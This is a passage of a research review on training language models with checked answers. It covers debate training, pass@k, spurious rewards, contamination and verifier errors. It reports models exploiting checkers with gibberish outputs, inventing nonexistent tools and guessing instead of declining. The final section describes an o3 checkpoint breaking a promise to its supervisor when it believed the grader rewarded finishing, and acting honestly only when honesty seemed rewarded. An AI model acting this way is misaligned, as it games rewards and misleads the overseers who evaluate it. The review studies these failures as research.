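With Llama-3.1-8B, the trained *MALT* team scored 57.25% on MATH by taking the most common answer from three runs, compared with 49.5% for the untrained model on its own. Without the vote, the trained team scored 52.25% and the untrained team 51.75%, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain to the labels.

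*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) replaced the known answers in training with the answer that most of the models gave at the end of a debate. After one round of training on 500 questions, a team built from the 4-billion-parameter model Phi-3 scored 58.8% on MATH, compared with 51.8% for STaR, which uses known answers. This doesn't show that majority votes make better labels than known answers, because the team also debated during the test, while STaR produces a single model. Even without this training, copies of Phi-3 scored 53.4% by debating.

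Zhou, Huang and Liao (2025), in *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, instead used the known answers to guide the debate. A small student model, Mistral-7B, discussed questions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to four rounds. After each round, the models that had answered wrongly reflected on their mistakes, and those that had answered correctly gave them feedback. A correct and an incorrect reply to the same prompt then formed a preference pair. Each reply's label depends on whether its own answer is correct, not on an estimate of how the reply affects later turns.

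The student's average accuracy on MATH and three subjects from MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 24.0% to 38.2%. But fine-tuning on correct replies alone had brought it to 36.0%, so the preference pairs added only about two percentage points. Most of the benefit probably came from the three much stronger teachers.

### Tests on other models and tasks

*ACC-Collab* used small models and mostly question answering. It also tested each team on the benchmark it was trained on, so the results don't show how a team would do in an unfamiliar subject.

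A year later, two of them used the method as a baseline in *How to Train a Leader* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025), testing slightly newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on MMLU, BBH and MATH. The results were less impressive than the original ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, *ACC-Collab* scored 76.1%, 80.2% and 69.8% on the three benchmarks, while untrained debate among three copies of the same model scored 75.9%, 79.9% and 72.0%. Llama-3.1-8B gained two or three points over untrained debate on MMLU and BBH but lost almost five on MATH, falling from 53.3% to 48.5%. Gemma-2-9B gained between half a point and 2.5 points on each benchmark. The untrained debates had three participants and *ACC-Collab* only two, which may partly explain the weaker results, but the large BoolQ gains don't carry over to every kind of question.

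*How to Train a Leader* avoids labelling the other models' remarks. Estornell and colleagues trained only one model, the leader, to read the answers of three untrained models and write its own. They used a version of GRPO that rewarded the leader for a correct final answer and for the right format. With Qwen2.5-7B as the leader, the four models together scored 78.2% on MMLU, 88.2% on BBH and 76.2% on MATH. These scores were higher than *ACC-Collab*'s on all three benchmarks, at least with Qwen2.5-7B.

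No published test of *ACC-Collab* seems to use an open-ended task or a model with more than 9 billion parameters. Motwani and colleagues did not test their own method on much larger models either, because they lacked the computing power.

Models that train together may also come to depend on each other. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), debate partners with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters that had trained together on GSM8K lost a lot of accuracy when paired with partners from other training runs. Training each model alongside an adversarial partner reduced the drop. *ACC-Collab*'s actors seem to depend less on their partners, since the Llama-3 actor lost only two points on BoolQ with an untrained critic, but nobody seems to have paired them with critics from a different team.

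Preference training for teams has since moved beyond question answering. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained teams to write, code, use software tools and plan trips. They labeled whole runs instead of single remarks, preferring whichever of two attempts at the same task had the higher total reward. The trained teams performed nearly as well as teams that had learned directly from the reward. But their annotator, whether a person or a model, already has access to a reward function that scores each run.

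## Why checked answers raise scores on question-answering benchmarks

Gains as large as R1-Zero's on the AIME could have several causes. The answer check may give the model information it lacks, or the training may teach it to do exactly what the test measures. The training may also make the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, or help it recall test questions it saw in pretraining. These causes can operate together, but they have different implications for tasks without known answers.

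### Outside information and cheap attempts

An answer check compares each output with a stored correct answer, so the result doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own outputs. Suppose a model answers the problem about Natalia's clips ten times, giving 24 with high confidence in six samples and the correct answer, 72, in the other four. If the model graded itself, training would probably reinforce the mistake. With the answer check, training reinforces the four correct outputs instead.

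Each check provides very little information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model may write thousands or millions of tokens before the check returns a single bit, correct or wrong. By that count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million outputs supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, less than a megabyte. Training on so little information is only practical if each attempt takes little compute.

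Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that being able to repeat attempts, which he calls "grindability", matters as much as being able to check them. In coding, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the same software and have them all attempt the same missing feature. Ordering an item from a website is just as easy to check, but Amazon would soon block a thousand bots trying the same checkout. Developers can build copies of such sites, but this takes a lot of work at present. Nobody can copy a court case or a new business and rerun it with one decision changed, and the result may take years.

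Patel uses this to explain why models have improved more slowly at operating computers than at coding. He also mentions other reasons, such as less good training data with images, so the comparison is only suggestive. But his argument fits how GRPO works, because GRPO gets no training signal from a single attempt with no other to compare it with. The teacher who asked about retraining has the same problem, since she can try only one of her two plans.

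### The reward is the test score

RLVR maximizes the average mark on the training questions, and a benchmark score is the average mark on the test questions. The same kind of program often does the marking in both cases, so only the questions differ, and even those tend to be similar. Pang and colleagues, for example, trained on one part of GSM8K and tested on another. Human preferences are less directly connected to benchmark scores, because a rater can like an output that ends in the wrong number.

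A model can therefore raise its score by learning the answer format the test requires. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized for math, by rewarding it for putting anything in the box where the program looks for the final answer, whether or not the answer was correct. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose by 13.8 percentage points from 49.4%.

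Some of these gains don't require training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding an irrelevant piece of text to the prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting version with a good prompt before anyone credits reinforcement learning with better reasoning. That seems a fair minimum, since a prompt with a few worked examples takes almost no effort to write.

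### How pass@1 can rise while pass@64 falls

Training can only reinforce correct outputs that the model sometimes produces, so it is unclear whether training adds any ability or just makes existing successes more frequent. Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model has a chance $p$ of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct is $1-(1-p)^k$.

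Consider a test with two questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of answering question A | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of answering question B | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 17.5% | 45.1% |
| Average pass@64 | 98.1% | 53.1% |

The model now solves A almost every time, so its ordinary score more than doubles. This improvement doesn't raise its score with 64 attempts, because it was already almost certain to solve A at least once. Its chance of solving B at least once in 64 attempts drops from 96.2% to 6.2%.

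This could happen if training favors a style of solution that works for A and most other questions but not for B. The loss is also hard to reverse, because a model that succeeds on B only 0.1% of the time rarely produces a correct output to learn from.

### Sampling the starting model hundreds of times

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared starting models with versions trained with RLVR, using the same prompts and up to 1,024 samples per question. The math models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other tests covered code and problems with images.

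To reduce noise, they drew $n$ samples, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct answers in 128 samples, for example, pass@64 is about 75%.

The trained models were better at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. The 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

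Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in math, since a model that tries hundreds of times may reach the right answer by accident. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't seem to explain the result on GSM8K.

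They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. Each table cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent.

| | Training questions | Other Omni-MATH questions | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
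| 450 steps | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose almost as much on unseen Omni-MATH questions as on the training questions. Over the next 300 steps, it rose by 16.4 points on the training questions and only 3.2 on the unseen ones. So the early gains extended to new questions of the same kind, while most of the later gains were specific to the questions the model was trained on.

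Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes correct answers easier to sample without adding new reasoning abilities. The table supports the first claim better than the second. Pass@256 on the unseen Omni-MATH questions fell by 5.2 points over the whole run, but by less than a point in the first 150 steps. On MATH-500, it rose by one point in the first 150 steps and ended 0.8 points below where it started. They used only two AIME problems to show that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the starting model.

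The rise from 10.2% to 28.3% on unseen questions is useful even if the starting model would eventually have solved the same problems. Someone who asks a question once gets one answer, and even if they had 256, they might not be able to tell which was correct. There is also plenty of room to improve, since pass@1 after training was still about 40 points below the starting model's pass@256.

### Longer training and combined skills

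One reply is that Yue and colleagues stopped training too early. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports the criticism that many studies end after a few hundred steps, before the model has explored enough to find new strategies. Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) trains for much longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model eventually outweighs the reward. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained.

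NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such a run, which used about 16,000 GPU hours to train a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on 136,000 tasks from math, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on math and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Higher pass@1 alone doesn't answer Yue and colleagues' objection, but *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL also found solutions that sampling the starting model did not reach. The largest gains came where that model had been weak.

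Resetting the reference model can't fully explain the difference. Yue and colleagues' main runs had no penalty for diverging from a reference model, and pass@256 still fell. When they added a small penalty, pass@128 became much worse. The variety of tasks may matter more, though nobody seems to have separated its effect from that of longer training.

Another reply is that models do learn new skills in reinforcement learning, by combining old ones. A model may know how to reverse a string and how to double its last letter, yet fail when it has to do one after the other. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* makes this case using string transformations like these. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 36 from 3, 5 and 7 with (5 + 7) × 3. After training, models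 could handle more numbers than they had practiced with and solutions with unfamiliar structures, although some structures remained difficult.

The cleanest test would use a model whose pretraining data is fully known, and *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* does this with a small artificial language of rewriting rules. A model rewarded only for correct final answers solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even when the pretrained model was given many more samples. Fine-tuning on correct outputs alone, as in STaR, helped at first and then leveled off. This is good evidence that, at least in an artificial setting, RLVR can do more than make frequent answers more frequent.

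In other experiments, training did less to help models combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate math skills often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed two together. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the earlier fine-tuning data had contained some two-part examples. Without them, the model didn't improve at all, even though it had the individual skills.

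These results are easier to reconcile if models need to practice combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practicing separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, and that practice on the combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

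By late 2026, the claim that RLVR can't add new abilities to a model looks too strong. A narrower claim has held up better, which is that short training on a narrow set of problems mostly makes the model more likely to give solutions it could already produce.

### Gains from random rewards

If training mainly brings out what a model can already do, the rewards may not need to be very accurate. Shao and colleagues tested this by replacing the known answers with progressively worse signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and measured the gain on MATH-500:

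| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The known answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about the answer, gave Qwen almost three-quarters of the full gain. Llama and OLMo models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, barely improved with random or wrong rewards and sometimes got worse. Even for Qwen, the pattern was weaker on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model. Rewarding correct answers worked clearly better there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

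Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code in more of its solutions. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random or wrong rewards increased the share with code to over 90%. Simply forcing each solution to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

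Random rewards should cancel on average, so it is less obvious how a coin toss could strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one batch. Above the upper limit, the algorithm ignores updates that would raise the probability further but keeps those that would lower it. Below the lower limit, it does the reverse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. If the limits are 20% above and below the old probability, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can then affect the token only at the lower limit, where it favors increases. As a result, tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

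When the reward was based on correct answers, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language. So it learned something from the known answers that it didn't learn from rewards assigned by coin toss, even though the final scores were fairly close.

### Memorized benchmark questions

Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, benchmark contamination, in which Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the model, it completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2.0% correctly.

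Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten calculation steps to exclude questions the model might have memorized. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains or none, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. With correct rewards, the model's typical score rose above the starting model's best of 16 attempts, though 16 is few compared with the hundreds of attempts Yue and colleagues used.

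Contamination is hard to dispute, but it may not explain the whole effect. Random arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in ways besides being new, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers because exact ones were so rare. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate on familiar problems when the numbers were changed, which it couldn't have done from memorized answers alone. The two accounts are compatible, since the pretraining data may well have included benchmark problems with solutions in Python.

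Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, lists habits, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations and considers the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to estimate how much a model can do before it gets any feedback about correctness.

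Contamination also complicates the pass@k dispute, because a starting model that has memorized a solution will probably produce it at least once in hundreds of samples. However, the Qwen models tested by Wu and colleagues could complete almost none of the problems in Minerva, where Yue and colleagues found their nine-point gap. Memorization is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for that gap.

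### What a higher score shows

These findings suggest several controls for anyone who wants to attribute a higher score to known answers:

- Train models from several families, because a method that works on Qwen may fail elsewhere.
- Run the same training with random rewards, and count only the gain beyond that.
- Test on questions written after the model's pretraining, or check whether it can complete the old ones from their first half.
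- Give the starting model an equally good prompt and the same number of attempts, and report pass@k for a range of k.
- Record how often each model declines to answer.

The last control matters because guessing can raise a score. Tu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, the reasoning model built from it, on factual questions. V3 left 480 questions unanswered, and R1 left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both models attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), but its accuracy on the newly attempted questions was modest. A benchmark that gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" rewards this extra guessing, although a user might prefer to be told that the model doesn't know.

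Comparing a trained model only with the original also doesn't show how much each stage of training contributed. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in AI training runs. On unfamiliar variants of the tasks, fine-tuning on correct example answers raised its score by 51.5 points out of 100, and 60 steps of GRPO afterwards added 0.33. GRPO without the examples added only 3.0. The fine-tuned model tended to repeat the same mistake in every sample, which left GRPO few differences to learn from. The experiment was tiny, costing less than $10, and longer training might have done more.

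When a score rises under these controls, the model has become more likely to answer that kind of question correctly on the first try. This is most of what matters to a student with a math problem. A higher score doesn't show that the model can solve problems it could never solve before, because the score can rise when the model uses an old solution more often. It also doesn't show that the model would give the teacher better advice about retraining, since neither the training nor the test included anything like her letter.

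## What an answer check gets wrong and what it cannot see

The calculations so far assumed that the answer check always grades the final answer accurately. Real checks make mistakes, and each mistake puts a wrong label into the training data. Even a flawless check gives a lucky guess the same label as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

### Correct answers that fail the check

Most answer checks for math are rule-based, meaning a programmer has written rules for deciding when two answers are the same. No set of rules covers every case. For example, if the stored answer is "3 hours" and no rule converts units, an output that ends in "180 minutes" fails.

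*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checks on four collections of math problems. The standard was GPT-4o's judgement, which agreed closely with human annotators on 1,000 outputs. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the checks rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder collections. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40% of correct answers. The checks rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solved harder questions whose answers are more difficult to match.

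The error rate also depends on how a developer sets up the check. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit of four setups of common math checks. Each setup was given the same list of correct answers, each written differently from the stored answer. The setups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the list. Two setups of the same software disagreed on about half the list, so developers who use the same program may still train on quite different labels.

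Suppose three of eight outputs about Natalia's clips reach the right answer, but one writes it as "six dozen" and the check marks it wrong. With GRPO, correct grading would have given that output an advantage of +1.29. Instead, only two of the eight outputs pass, and its advantage is (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so training makes a correct solution less likely because of how its answer was worded.

### What the errors do to preference pairs

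A model-based check asks a language model whether two answers match. It can recognize that "six dozen" matches "72", but it accepts more wrong answers than a rule-based check. *Checking the Checkers* reports a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based check rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model-based check rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

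Let $p$ be the chance that an output is correct, $a$ the share of wrong answers that the check accepts and $b$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, then

$$P(\text{preferred output is correct}) = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}$$

$$P(\text{rejected output is wrong}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-a)}{(1-p)(1-a)+pb}$$

The table shows how many preference pairs would be useful, calculated from the MATH-500 error rates. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to answer each question correctly.

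| Check and model accuracy | Correct output preferred to wrong one | Both correct or both wrong | Wrong output preferred to correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, 50% | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Rule-based, 90% | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Model-based, 50% | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Model-based, 90% | 30% | 67% | 3% |

The labels become less reliable as the model improves. When a model is right 90% of the time, it produces few wrong outputs, so almost half of the outputs rejected by even the rule-based check are correct. When both solutions in a preference pair are correct, the model learns little from the pair except how to format its answers.

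Reversed pairs are fairly rare in all four cases, which helps explain why training can still work with a poor check. A correct output gets an average mark of $1-b$ and a wrong one gets $a$. The difference, $J = 1-a-b$, is 0.90 for the rule-based check and 0.50 for the model-based one. As long as $J$ is positive, random errors should mostly slow learning down. If $J$ is zero, the marks carry no information, and if it is negative, wrong answers get higher marks on average than correct ones.

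*Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean marks. That is a surprisingly small drop for a $J$ of only 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the marks reversed, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4, so the formula is a rough guide at best. False acceptances also do more harm than false rejections at the same $J$. In a coding experiment, the model scored 20.8 with a clean check. With $J$ at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

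### Wrong answers that the model learns to produce

Errors in an answer check do far more harm if the model can trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* rigged the check for some arithmetic tasks to accept wrong outputs that contained the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a normal check. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word instead, accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

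Huang and colleagues saw the same thing without any rigging. They first combined a rule-based check with a small language model that rechecked only the answers the rules had rejected. This improved Qwen2.5-7B's average on six math benchmarks to 57.3%, from 55.0% with the rules alone, though training took about 26% longer.

They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker, and it became more accurate on a fixed set of outputs. But after about 450 rounds of training with the improved checker, rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same outputs did not. Qwen had learned to produce answers that the checker wrongly accepted, such as a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. The best average score in that run was 55.6%, barely above the score with the rules alone, and accuracy later collapsed.

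A test on fixed outputs could not have shown this, because nobody had thought to include a lone bracket among the answers. Using a larger checker does not fully solve the problem. Qwen2.5-72B accepted such symbols only 0.4% of the time, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a math specialist of the same size, accepted them 18.9% of the time. Checkers that gave a verdict without writing out reasoning were much harder to fool this way. When Huang and colleagues trained with one of these checkers, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that written reasoning gives an output more opportunity to influence the verdict.

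Tests for computer code also tend to accept some wrong programs. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software, in which an automated attacker found, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a wrong repair that passed the tests. Weak tests don't always ruin training. In another experiment, they raised the training reward by about eight points while accuracy on separate problems hardly changed. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, so the model was apparently getting credit for mistakes it would have made anyway.

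### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose a model reliably answers 60% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly and picks at random on the rest. With four options, it picks correctly on a quarter of the remaining 40%, or 10% of all questions. It scores 70%, and about 14% (10/70) of its correct answers are lucky. With two options, as in the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, it scores 80%, and 25% (20/80) of its correct answers are lucky.

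Lucky guesses make up a larger share of the correct outputs that training uses. If a model always answers correctly on the questions it knows and guesses on the rest, the known questions yield no preference pairs, because every answer in the group is correct. With four options and groups of eight, about 90% of the guessed questions give groups with both right and wrong answers. Every preferred output is then a lucky guess, although luck accounts for only 14% of all correct answers. Real models partially know many things, so the true share lies between 14% and 100%.

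Purely random guesses do limited damage. On average, the reasoning before a lucky guess is no better or worse than the reasoning before an unlucky one, so the effects should largely cancel over many questions, though the model may still memorize the answers to those particular questions. Guesses that follow a rule of thumb do more damage. If the longest option is correct 40% of the time, a model that always picks it will beat one that guesses at random, and training will teach it to look at the length of the options.

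Lucky guesses are rare when the answer is a number like 72, but shortcuts are still possible. *Checking the Checkers* describes a logic benchmark in which models must write a general rule for sorting examples into classes. The check tested only whether the examples were sorted correctly. After RLVR, one model skipped the rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks and listed the class of each example instead. Researchers prevented this with a check that tested the rule itself.

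Whether these are errors depends on what the developer wants. A lucky solution has the right label if the developer wants only correct final answers, but the label is a false acceptance if the developer wants valid reasoning, such as for a student learning from the solution.

There is some evidence that training on final answers improves the reasoning too. Tu and colleagues report that RLVR's gains often look larger when researchers count an output as correct only if its reasoning is also valid. But they warn that the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

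### Checking proofs

The weakness of an answer check is clearest with mathematical proofs, whose value is in their steps. A request to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational already states the conclusion, so any attempt can end with it and pass the check, even if its steps are wrong. DeepSeek's decision to leave proofs out of R1's training therefore made sense for a method that rewards final answers.

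One alternative is to have the model write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a computer checks every step. This removes almost all doubt about the steps, but Lean only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and a translation mistake can make the problem trivial or impossible. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes an audit that recorded 4,833 such mistakes and other faults in five formal benchmarks. The auditors proved 398 of them by machine.

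The other alternative is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution written in ordinary language. Such models can give high scores to arguments that only look good. In one experiment in the same survey, a model trained with GRPO to maximize a process reward model's scores lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers only rephrased its solutions. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K when step scores replaced the answer check as its reward.

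Step scores seem safer when they only supplement the answer check. Researchers avoided this kind of exploitation by using the process reward model only when every output in a group had failed the answer check. Those groups would otherwise have provided no training signal, so even imperfect step scores can help. This method still needs a known answer to check outputs against, which a proof doesn't have.

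### Why guessing pays

Giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing in training, as it does on benchmarks. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected mark for answering is $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$, while the mark for declining is 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected mark whenever the model has any chance of being right, even 1%.

GRPO pushes a model away from declining to answer when "I don't know" gets the same mark of 0 as a wrong answer. Suppose seven of eight outputs say "I don't know" and the eighth is a wild guess that happens to be right. The guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven honest outputs get −0.38 each. If the guess is wrong, all eight marks are 0 and nothing changes, so the model can only learn to favor guessing.

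A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, the expected mark is $p-(1-p)c$, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, when it is more than 75% sure. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong dosage does more harm than a wrong quiz answer, so one fixed value can't suit every user.

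Measurements of trained models fit the argument fairly well. Tu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left only 63. Accuracy on the questions that all versions attempted stayed at about 17%, so the training made the model answer more often without increasing its knowledge.

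Reinforcement learning is not the only cause, however. A version fine-tuned on R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning of its own, left 76 questions unanswered. It may have copied R1's habit of rarely declining a question. Any training on examples that always contain an answer could have a similar effect.

Fewer refusals would matter less if the model's confidence showed when to distrust it. Researchers measure this with calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident and right 30% of the time has an error of 0.6. In Tu and colleagues' tests, the Qwen model's calibration error barely changed after reinforcement learning, from 0.591 to 0.600. The error was lower for R1 (0.317) than for DeepSeek-V3 (0.496). So training on checked answers does not always make confidence less reliable, but an error of 0.317 is still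 large.

### Inventing tools that don't exist

Models that use software tools can also fail to decline impossible requests. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests based on 296 tools, such as one for the current time in Park Forest Village, and then gave the model no tools. The right response was to say that the request was impossible, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made up a tool in 34.8% of cases. After training with GRPO on tasks that required tools, it did so in 90.2%. When the model was given one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, the same training raised the failure rate from 54.7% to 100%.

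The rate of invented tools also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K, which has nothing to do with tools, so the increase doesn't only mean that the model had learned to use tools everywhere. A general decline in following instructions doesn't explain it either, since the tool-trained model's score on a test of this fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%.

They attribute most of the increase to reasoning. When they trained the model to call tools directly, without writing out its thoughts first, it invented tools in 41.4% of cases, compared with 90.2% when it reasoned first. But the model that reasoned also learned the task much better, with a final reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so some of the difference may come from how much each model learned.

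A reasoning model doesn't have to behave this way, either. Qwen3-32B invented tools in only 8.8% of cases with its thinking mode on and 5.1% with it off. It did much worse when an irrelevant tool was available, failing about half the time in both modes. Yin and colleagues reduced the problem in their own model with DPO, but this made the model less useful on ordinary tasks.

### Rewarding honest confidence

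Instead of choosing a penalty for wrong answers, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that as well. Let $r$ be the usual mark, 1 or 0, and $q$ the stated probability of being correct. The reward becomes

$$R = r - (q-r)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of weather forecasts. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it claims 90%, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57, and the expected reward is 0.30 − 0.57 = −0.27. If it claims 30%, the expected penalty is 0.21 and the expected reward is 0.09.

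Reporting a confidence of $q=p$ maximizes the expected reward for every value of $p$. The expected penalty is then $p(1-p)$, which leaves an expected reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This increases with $p$, so training still rewards finding answers that are more likely to be correct. The model will still answer when it is unsure, but the reward now favors stating that uncertainty, and the user can decide whether to use an answer given with 30% confidence.

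The calculation describes only the best possible behavior under this reward. Training may not reach it, and the developer still needs the known answer to calculate $r$.

### Learning to please the grader

A model can get high marks by solving the problem or by predicting what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards correct solutions, both approaches lead to the same outputs and receive the same preference labels, so a more accurate answer check can't distinguish them.

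Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them after training. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared their behavior.

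They used fine-tuning to give the model these beliefs because stating them in the prompt might look like a test. A capable model could then produce whatever behavior it predicted the evaluators wanted, which would make the measurement unreliable.

In one task, the model had made its supervisor a promise that it had to break to finish the work. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run aimed at improving capabilities.

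| | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version broke its promise | 40% | 24% |
| Late version broke its promise | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was very honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so it might have scored very well on an ordinary honesty test.

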